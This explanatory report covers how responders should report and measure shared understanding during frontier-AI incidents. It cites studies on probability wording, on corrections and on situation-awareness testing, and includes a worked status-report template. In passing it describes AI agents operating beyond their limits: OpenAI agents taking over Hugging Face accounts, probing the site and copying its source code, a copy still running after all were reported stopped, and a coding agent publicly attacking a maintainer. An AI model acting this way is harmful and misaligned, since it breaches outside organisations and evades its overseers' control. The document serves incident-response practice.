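Suppose an action causes a loss of C but would prevent a loss of L if the suspicion is correct. The action is worthwhile when the probability that the suspicion is correct is greater than C/L. If pausing forty agents for an hour would waste 20 person-hours, and cleaning up after an agent that enters another company's systems would take 2,000, pausing them is worthwhile at any probability above 1 per cent. Waiting for a better estimate makes sense only if it could change the decision and little harm will happen meanwhile.

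The level of certainty therefore depends on the action. The suggestions below are judgements based on how easily each action can be undone.

| Action | What happens if the suspicion is wrong | Evidence to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Pause other copies of the agent | Staff restart the test | A plausible suspicion |
| Ask a company to check its systems | Its staff lose an hour or so | A specific account, address or time to check |
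| Take a customer service offline | Thousands of people wait | A probable fault, or a smaller chance of severe harm |
| Name the responsible company in public | The company may suffer lasting damage | Matching evidence from both organisations |

A team can report its observations before it can explain them. Legal deadlines can also start before there is proof. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), a planned US rule for critical infrastructure would generally give an organisation 72 hours to report a substantial incident, starting when it reasonably believes one has occurred. The White House was still reviewing that rule in November.

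### What readers understand by "likely"

In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was "a serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

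US intelligence agencies now follow a standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, that assigns a range to each term.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

British analysts use a similar scale with some different terms. Their "realistic possibility" means a probability of 40 to just under 50 per cent, which few readers would guess.

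A standard doesn't help readers who haven't learned it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested the American terms on 924 people in an online experiment, *Verbal probabilities* (2019). When participants saw only the words, about 32 per cent of their interpretations matched the official ranges. This rose to 66 per cent when the range appeared in brackets after the term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Offering the ranges through a link or a pop-up box did not help much. Executives in the middle of an incident may respond differently from these participants, but adding the range takes a few seconds, so there is little reason not to.

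The American standard also separates how likely something is from how much confidence the analyst has in that estimate. Analysts must not combine the two in one sentence, because readers confuse them. A responder could write, "Copy 27 is likely (55–80%) to still be running. Our confidence is low because its machine does not respond." The second sentence shows that the estimate could change quickly if somebody reached the machine.

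### Corrections that readers notice

People often keep using a claim after reading that it is false. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert demonstrated this in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994) with a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that paint and gas cylinders were in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers still blamed the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire. Fewer did so if the messages included another cause, such as arson.

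A responder who withdraws a claim in a status report should therefore also give the correct information. "Update 4 was wrong about the number of stopped agents" leaves readers with only the old number. It is better to write "38, not 39", explain the mistake, and name any decision that may depend on the wrong number. The correction should go to everyone who received the original report.

The claim that OpenAI's models were all shut down by 23 July had to be corrected on 29 July. Published reports can also need correcting. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, an independent researcher found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and tested the site's systems as early as 13 May. Researchers told Reuters that this appeared to go beyond OpenAI's August report, though they had no evidence of a breach in May.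 OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity the researcher found. OpenAI could add a dated note to its August report saying which of the new findings it accepts and which it disputes.

### The 72-hour proposal

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes a timetable for reporting under uncertainty. In the first six hours, the developer preserves its logs, separates what it observed from what it thinks happened, and pauses access to the model where possible. By the end of the first day, it writes a preliminary report, which an independent evaluator should be able to challenge. On the second day, experts assess the evidence while officials decide whether to halt access or warn others. By the third day, the public should know who is investigating and when to expect more news. Xiyue describes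 the timetable as an early-stage proposal meant to invite criticism, and says the periods mark changes of emphasis rather than strict phases.

The strongest part is the preliminary report, which would rank the competing explanations, give a confidence level for each conclusion, identify missing evidence and preserve any disagreement among the investigators. The uncertainty would then remain when someone shortens the report, unlike the comparison of foam sizes, which was dropped before it reached managers of the Columbia flight. However, the explanation ranked first could become the official theory, and OpenAI's working theory in early July turned out to be badly wrong. Investigators could reduce this risk by writing next to each explanation what evidence would rule it out.

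The timetable is harder to defend when an agent is still active. The agents copied Hugging Face's source code about 44 hours after the first disclosure. Even if someone had spotted that disclosure immediately, officials following Xiyue's timetable would still have been deciding whom to warn when the copying happened. A developer should call an affected company as soon as it has an account or address the company can check. The slower timetable makes more sense for the incidents the proposal mainly describes, in which a model may have produced a working attack and nobody yet knows whether anyone has used it.

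An independent check within a day is also ambitious. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and still had to leave much of the reading to AI systems. An evaluator who arrived on the first day could usefully check the developer's main claims against the logs, but could not vouch for the whole account.

### A worked reporting cycle

Help Net Security reports that CISA lost time early in its response to the exposed cloud keys because it had no playbook for that kind of incident and had to write one as it worked. An AI developer can settle most of its reporting cycle before a test begins.

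In this example, any of the following events triggers a report within 15 minutes to a duty executive who has the authority to pause agents:

- An agent does something that contradicts a written safety claim about the test.
- Someone finds a sign that the agents have affected an outside organisation.
- A monitor stops working, or a scheduled report doesn't arrive.
- A responder discovers an error in an earlier report that could change a decision.
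- New information brings a decision deadline forward.

The triggers apply at every level of severity. Between triggered reports, the team follows this schedule:

| Severity | Responders | Executives | Affected organisations | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: an agent is active outside its limits, or may be | Live record, with key lines checked every 15 minutes | Every 2 hours | Every hour, by telephone | Every 4 hours |
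| 2: all agents have stopped, but the extent of the harm is unknown | Live record, with key lines checked every hour | Every 4 hours | Every 4 hours | Daily |
| 3: the extent is known and repairs continue | Daily | Daily | Daily | Weekly |

At the highest level, affected organisations get reports more often than executives do because they may have to disconnect systems themselves. The government column covers information that helps officials warn others, while formal notices have their own legal deadlines.

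The intervals are judgements, and the formula can only help a team check whether they are consistent with its beliefs. Rearranged, it gives k = 2c/T², the rate at which old information would have to waste people's time for an interval of T to be the best one. If a short report takes one person-hour, a two-hour interval implies that k is 0.5. A daily interval implies that k is only about 0.0035, so each hour of age would waste about 12 seconds of one person's time for every hour of the incident. That rate is plausible during repairs but not while an agent is loose.

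Other groups have linked speed to severity. RockCyber's *ai incident response playbook* describes a draft from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes software security guidance. The draft allows one hour to respond to a critical attack in progress and up to a week for a minor finding. It is at version 0.0.0 and covers response times rather than reports, so it doesn't show that the intervals above are right.

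Each group of readers needs its own version of the status report. The Frontier Model Forum wants actionable information to reach the right people in time, which is harder if everyone gets the same long document. Responders get the whole live record. Executives get the decision, its deadline and the consequences of being wrong. Affected organisations get the accounts, addresses and times they need to search their own logs, plus a phone number. Officials get the signs that would help other possible victims recognise the same activity, and a list of what the developer still doesn't know. One person should check all the versions against the same set of facts so that the figures match.

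The one-page template below is filled in as the team might complete it for the chief operating officer at 08:10, after finding copy 27.

> **Incident update 5, unscheduled.** We sent this update at 08:10 and checked the facts at 08:05. It replaces update 4. We will send the next update by 09:30.
>
> **Decision:** The chief operating officer must decide by 08:30 whether to start the customer-service agents at 09:00. The incident commander still recommends waiting until noon.
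>
> **Current state:** All 40 test agents have stopped. The analyst checked each one against the list of running programs. We know of two affected companies and have spoken to both.
>
> **Changed since update 4:** We found copy 27 running and stopped it at 07:58. It had contacted a payroll company at 07:20. We reached that company at 08:03.
>
> **Correction:** Update 4 said that 39 agents had stopped. The right number was 38. We had counted copy 12 as stopped because its log showed no new entries, but it was still running. We stopped it at 08:01.
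>
> **Cause:** The likely cause is a fault in the test software (55–80%). The customer-service agents do not use that software. Our confidence is low because we have examined only one log.
>
> **Unknown:** We do not know whether the fault is in the model instead. If it is, the customer-service agents could contact outside companies too. The research team expects to know by 11:00.
>
> **Help needed:** We need a lawyer for the 08:45 call with the payroll company.
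>
> **Questions:** The duty analyst can answer questions at extension 4410.

Finding copy 27 triggered this update, which reached the chief operating officer 20 minutes before her deadline. The scheduled update at 09:30 would have come half an hour after the agents started. This update gives the full current state as well as the changes, so an executive who comes out of a meeting to find four updates can safely read just the latest. *The Age of Information* makes the same point about sensors, where the newest update makes older ones unnecessary only if it describes the complete state.

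Some evidence supports parts of the template. The bracketed probability follows Wintle and colleagues' experiment, and the correction follows Johnson and Seifert's, although neither experiment tested people running a response. The separate lines for unknowns and questions come from what went wrong during Katrina and the Columbia flight. The order of the headings, the 15-minute limit and the three severity levels are based on judgement, and a team should change them if they don't work in an exercise.

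The team can report less often once someone other than the person who stopped the agents has confirmed that they are all stopped, every affected organisation has acknowledged the latest report, and two reports in a row have changed nobody's decision. It should announce the new interval in the last report of the old schedule, or readers may mistake the longer silence for a fault. If a trigger occurs, the team returns to the faster schedule.

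Reports can stop when no decisions are pending, the search for other copies is complete, and someone outside the response team is responsible for each remaining question. These conditions are also a judgement, but OpenAI's leftover checkpoint shows why the search should be one of them. A team that had stopped reporting on 23 July might have had no routine way to tell everyone about the checkpoint on the 29th.

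## How to test whether reporting produces a shared picture

In the overnight example, the team sent its fifth update 20 minutes before the chief operating officer's deadline. A manager reviewing the night could count five updates, all on time, but couldn't tell from the count whether the chief operating officer had understood that the fault might be in the model, or whether the payroll company's security chief thought the danger was over.

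Awareness depends on what readers understand, so testing it means asking them and comparing their answers with the truth. Counting reports and checking whether they met deadlines measures only what senders do. During Katrina, the operations centre in Washington issued its 5 p.m. report on schedule, but the report misled the Secretary of Homeland Security. Similarly, a company can file a notice with a regulator within 72 hours without any official taking it in.

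Companies often don't test whether reports produce a shared picture, even when they rehearse. Many hold tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented incident. Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* cites advice from the software company CYGNVS to judge exercises by measures such as response time and whether people escalated properly. But a message can reach the right person quickly and still leave that person with the wrong idea. Some exercises don't measure even that much, and a security researcher told Hurley that many organisers have no clear aim.

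### Stopping an exercise to ask questions

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley introduced in 1988, tests people's knowledge in the middle of a simulation. It works like this:

1. Before the exercise, researchers work out what each participant needs to know and write questions about it. Some questions cover facts, some their meaning and some what will happen next.
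2. They stop the simulation at a time the participants can't predict and hide all the displays.
3. Each participant answers the questions alone.
4. The exercise staff record the correct answers for that moment.
5. The simulation resumes, and the researchers repeat the process at later stops.
6. They score each person's answers against the truth and then compare people with one another.

In *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009) used the technique with 17 people training to coordinate military rescues. The trainees worked in four teams in separate places, and the staff gave each new piece of information to only one team, which had to pass it on. Over five scenarios, the researchers stopped the exercise 15 times and asked seven questions, such as how many incidents were under way, who was coordinating each one and how dangerous it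 was.

Some trainees reported incidents that didn't exist, because they had imagined one or confused one incident with another. If a trainee reported four incidents when there were three, the researchers multiplied the trainee's score on the other questions by 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, so that the score wouldn't overstate the trainee's awareness.

Saner and colleagues expected people closely connected to the central team to share the most awareness, but found the opposite. This may be because the central team had to follow every rescue, while the other teams could concentrate on their own. The result comes from one group of trainees, but it is a reason to test an incident commander at least as carefully as everyone else.

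### Ten questions for two people

Suppose the developer turns the overnight incident into an exercise. The staff stop it at 08:00 and ask the developer's response lead and a government officer the same ten questions. The lead answers eight correctly and the officer six.

| Result | Number of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 5 | Is any agent still active? |
| Only the lead is right | 3 | Which cloud account did the agents use? |
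| Only the officer is right | 1 | Has another developer reported similar activity? |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 1 | Has anyone reached the payroll company? Both say yes, but nobody has |
| Both are wrong in different ways | 0 | |

The two people agree on 6 questions out of 10, but only 5 of those answers are correct. Agreement is therefore 60 per cent and accurate agreement 50 per cent. Saner and colleagues count awareness as shared only if it is accurate, so they would not give credit for the shared answer that was wrong.

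The shared error matters most because the two people are unlikely to discover it by talking. If the officer names the wrong cloud account, the lead can correct him. But if both wrongly believe that somebody has warned the payroll company, she will agree when he mentions it, and the company still won't have been warned. A score that rewarded agreement would count this as a success.

Two people's individual scores limit how many questions they can both get right. If one person answers eight of ten questions correctly and the officer answers six, they must both be right on at least four and can both be right on at most six. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 4.8 questions on average, so a result of five is not much evidence that reports between them helped. The number could rise above six only if the officer learned more.

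The choice of formula matters too. Saner and colleagues compared two people's scores, p₁ and p₂, on each question by calculating:

similarity = 1 − |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂)

Each score was the share of incidents for which the person answered that question correctly. Two people who each answered correctly for half the incidents would get a perfect similarity of 1, even if one was right about the first half and the other about the second. The formula gives 0.86 for the totals in the example, 0.8 and 0.6. It is safer to count the individual answers that both people got right.

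Researchers should also decide before the exercise which answers the two people need to share, because deciding afterwards would let them explain away almost any gap. If the officer doesn't need the name of the cloud account, for example, that answer shouldn't count toward the shared score.

Two further questions would make the test more informative: how confident people are in their answers, and what they think their teammates know. Sulistyawati, Chui and Wickens (2008), in *Multi-method Approach to Team Situation Awareness*, put both kinds of question to participants in simulated air combat, asking about teammates' workload as well as their awareness. A confident wrong answer is dangerous because the person has no reason to check it. Asking the lead what she thinks the officer knows could reveal that she hasn't realised he needs a call.

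Some evidence links both accuracy and similarity to success. Mansikka, Harris and Virtanen (2023), in *Accuracy and Similarity of Team Situation Awareness in Simulated Air Combat*, studied 58 engagements involving 16 Finnish fighter pilots. Both measures were higher when the pilots succeeded, and the difference was largest for anticipating what would happen next. On a scale from 1 to 3, average accuracy in anticipating events was 2.51 in successful engagements and 1.88 in failed ones.

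But the pilots scored themselves afterwards while watching a replay. The scale also asked whether an error had harmed their decisions, which made a link between the scores and failure more likely. Mansikka and colleagues suggest that a team whose members share the same mistake may not realise they need to coordinate. They leave open whether such a team performs worse than one whose members are wrong in different ways.

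### Asking without stopping, and asking people to rate themselves

Researchers can also question participants while they work. In one version, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the displays stay visible and researchers record how quickly people answer. This seems well suited to testing a live record, since its readers are supposed to look things up. But a slow answer may only mean that the person was busy, and the question takes attention away from the incident.

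*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared these methods across 243 studies. Sensitivity, the ability to detect differences in awareness, was 94 per cent for SAGAT, 73 per cent for questions asked in real time and 64 per cent for SPAM. SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance equally well. SPAM interfered with people's work in 40 per cent of the studies examined for this problem. Endsley found that SAGAT did not interfere with performance or depend too heavily on memory.

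Endsley was reviewing her own invention, and studies that find no difference may be less likely to be published, which would make every method look more sensitive. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of earlier reviews by other researchers, also favours SAGAT as current best practice, though it notes that the technique can be awkward to use. The review draws partly on Endsley's work, so it is not fully independent.

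Self-ratings are easier to collect and interrupt nobody, because participants score their own awareness after the exercise. But these scores often have little relation to how well people answer when researchers test what they know. They seem to reflect confidence, and people tend to rate their awareness more highly after a success. An executive who had read that the agents were "contained" might give herself the top score while copy 27 was still running.

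An exercise should score decisions as well as answers to awareness questions, since an executive can understand an incident fully and still restart the agents too soon. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022) set out to examine a concern that the concept may not capture the mental processes behind good performance.

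### Whether testing individuals misses the system

Supporters of distributed situation awareness object that SAGAT examines people one at a time and so misses the system they work in. In a chemical fire that Stanton and colleagues describe, the commander ordered her crew out without learning the gas level. A researcher who had stopped the incident to ask her for the reading would have marked her wrong, although the response worked. SAGAT also hides the displays, which removes part of the system that the theory is meant to describe.

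Endsley replies that the person making a decision still needs to know enough to make it, and researchers choose SAGAT questions to suit that person's job. They would have asked the fire commander whether her crew was in danger, and she would have answered correctly.

This reply works if the researchers know in advance who needs what. That is harder to know in an AI incident, where the officer may need a detail that seemed to concern only the developer. Researchers can partly solve this problem by planting a fact with one participant and tracking whether it reaches the others. If it stops with the analyst, they can see that in the message log and learn from the executive's answers what she is missing as a result. The test then covers both the exchange that supporters of the distributed theory want to examine and the understanding that matters to Endsley.

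### What AI exercises have measured

In June 2024, CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with companies on an AI security incident. More than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, responding to a simulated attack on an AI-enabled system. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*, participants looked for opportunities to share information and assessed their response procedures. CISA planned a second exercise, with AI companies and infrastructure operators, to test a draft of its collaboration playbook.

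In HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*, officials and companies praised the first exercise, and Microsoft's chief cybersecurity adviser said that such exercises "drive learning and sharing". Neither account includes a test of what the participants understood, so they don't show whether the government and company experts left with the same picture of the simulated attack. The exercises may well still drive learning and sharing, and people who have met at one will find it easier to call each other later.

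Work from 2025 and 2026 has made exercises easier to repeat. *AgentBnB* (2025) describes a browser-based version of a security card game in which language models take part. Its developers tried it with a small group of graduate students. In *EduSOC* (2026), a student can question five colleagues played by language models, each with limited knowledge. The network specialist, for example, can discuss unusual connections but cannot confirm who owns an account. This setup is useful for testing reports because the student has to combine what different colleagues know.

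Other recent exercises have different purposes. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) presents 60-minute role-plays from In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool that officials are using to decide whether a politically explosive video is genuine. The Future Society, a non-profit, works with American and European officials to test how well existing AI laws would work in a crisis. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed in NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* that the company also holds preparedness exercises, but the article gives no results.

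None of these organisers appears to have published a measure of participants' awareness. Some of the exercises were meant for teaching rather than research, and a company may have private results, but outsiders can't use the exercises to judge which way of reporting works best.

Some researchers have tested written rules instead of people. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) applied a set of criteria to ten past cases. Under those criteria, a coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer for rejecting its work warranted an alert, while a network of more than 280 websites spreading Russian propaganda into AI training data warranted escalation. Such a test can show that a rule leads to a sensible decision when someone has all the facts, but not whether a tired analyst with half of them would apply it.

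*Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) proposes an exercise that is closer to the kind of test status reports need. The exercise would compare three ways of analysing a manipulation campaign as evidence arrives in stages. At each stage, participants would give their confidence, recommend a response and state what evidence would change their minds. Researchers would then assess their decisions, updates and records.

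*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes current response practices as fragmented and sometimes improvised, and calls for exercises and empirical tests of playbooks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information and found marked gaps in cross-border exercises and in learning from past incidents. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

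### Measures for real incidents

A response team can't pause a real incident and blank the screens to test what people know, but it can calculate several useful measures from its logs afterwards. People could manipulate any of these measures to make reporting look better than it was.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the person able to act | From the first recorded signal until someone with authority acknowledges it | Choose a later event as the first signal, or count an unread email as an acknowledgement |
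| Age of information at each decision | Time of the decision minus the time when somebody last checked the facts used | Put a new time on an old fact without checking it |
| Claims later corrected | Corrected claims as a share of all factual claims in the reports | Write vaguely, or leave errors uncorrected |
| Decisions that cite a report | Decisions whose record names a report, as a share of all recorded decisions | Add the citation afterwards, or cite every report |
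| Hours spent reporting | Time spent writing, checking and reading reports | Record the time as investigation, or make another organisation do the work |

In the case of OpenAI's message board, the length of the reporting delay depends heavily on the starting point. By 5 July, the news still had not reached the response leaders, eight days after the on-call staff's finding and about 40 days after the first observation in May. A company could honestly report either figure, so it should publish which event it counted from and which earlier signals it left out. Someone outside the response team should choose the starting event.

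When the chief operating officer made the decision at 08:30, the information was 25 minutes old, because the team had checked its facts at 08:05. The team should report the longest age as well as the average across all decisions, because an average could hide a decision that relied on facts from the previous day. Reviewers can compare a sample of the stated checking times with system logs to see whether anyone made the checks.

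Corrections are harder to interpret, because a team with none may have been accurate or may never have checked its earlier reports. A report of "good progress" will never need correcting because it is so vague. After the incident, a reviewer can check a random sample of claims and count separately the errors that responders caught themselves and those they missed. How long an error goes uncorrected also matters. For example, OpenAI's shutdown claim of 23 July stood for about six days. If managers punish people for corrections, people will make fewer of them and the reports will get worse.

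A citation shows only that a report was available. To see whether the report changed a decision, a team can ask the decision-maker to write down what she plans to do before she reads it, then compare that with what she decides afterwards. If the chief operating officer had planned to restart the customer-service agents and then kept them off, the report probably changed her mind. A report that confirms a good plan can also be worth reading. This test is practical for a few planned decisions, such as restarts, but not for an urgent order to stop an agent.

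The count of hours spent on reporting should include readers' time. A report that one person writes in an hour and thirty people each read for four minutes takes three person-hours. A team can reduce that figure by reporting less, but this may move the work to an affected company whose staff have to keep phoning for news.

It therefore helps to look at the measures together, because vague reports get fewer corrections but should also be cited in fewer decisions. Managers should not attach bonuses or penalties to any of the measures. Even if nobody manipulates the figures, they can't show which way of reporting is best, because severe incidents are rare and differ too much from one another. A worse incident will produce more reports and more confusion whatever method the team uses.

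### An experiment with three ways of reporting

A controlled experiment could give the same incident to different teams of four people: a response lead and an executive from a developer, the security chief of an affected company and a government officer. Language models could play the other roles, such as the analyst and the cloud company's support staff, with limits on what each role knows. The organisers would fix the important facts in advance and check the transcripts, because the models might otherwise give some teams extra clues.

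The organisers would assign teams at random to one of three groups:

- **Scheduled reports.** The response lead sends a standard report every 30 minutes, followed by a short call.
- **Live record.** Everyone can read and edit one shared document, with no scheduled reports.
- **Both.** The team keeps the document and also sends the report and holds the call.

Teammates in all three groups could telephone one another at any time. Each team would practice its own method for an hour and then work on the incident for three hours. Without equal practice, an unfamiliar method would look worse than it is.

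The incident would test reporting in four ways. An agent contacts an outside company, and only the analyst sees it. A report that all agents have stopped turns out to be wrong. A monitor goes silent. Finally, the executive has to decide whether to restart the agents while the government officer knows something that should make the executive wait.

The organisers would stop every team at the same three moments, chosen at random beforehand. Some should fall soon after a scheduled report and others just before the next. If every stop came five minutes after a report, the teams using schedules would look better informed than they usually were. At the last stop, participants would answer first with the displays hidden and then with them visible. A large improvement would mean the information was available but people hadn't absorbed it.

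The main outcome would be accurate agreement, averaged over the pairs of people whose decisions depend on each other. The researchers would also count shared errors, measure how long each planted fact took to reach the person who needed it, and record the hours spent reporting. Judges who didn't know which group a team was in would score its decisions.

For a rough sample size, suppose that accurate agreement typically varies between teams by 15 percentage points (the standard deviation, σ) and that a difference of 15 points between groups (δ) would be worth detecting. The number of teams needed in each group is about:

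n = 2 × (2.39 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 21

The 2.39 keeps the overall risk of a false positive at about 5 per cent across three comparisons, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The experiment would need 63 teams in total, or 252 people, for about a thousand person-hours. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 48 teams in each group, or 576 people. Nobody yet knows how much teams vary, so a pilot with eight teams in each group should come first. Students could take part in the pilot, but the full experiment needs people who do these jobs.

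If the live-record teams had higher accurate agreement and made better decisions without spending more time on reporting, that would be evidence against fixed reporting cycles. Three hours may be too short for a cycle to show its value, so a longer exercise with a change of shift would be a good second experiment.

The opposite result would count against live records, especially if their users gave many wrong answers with the displays hidden and still made bad decisions with the displays visible. A low score from memory would matter much less if users made good decisions by looking things up. If teams using both methods spent more time but did no better than teams using the better single method, that would count against the common compromise of adding scheduled reports to a live record.

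The third view is that the most important gaps are between organisations. To test it, the researchers could compare how often each team's developer lead and executive share accurate answers with how often pairs from different organisations do. If pairs from different organisations did so just as often, that would count against this view. But the participants would have no lawsuit to fear, so the experiment could not show whether a legal deadline would make a real developer disclose bad news.
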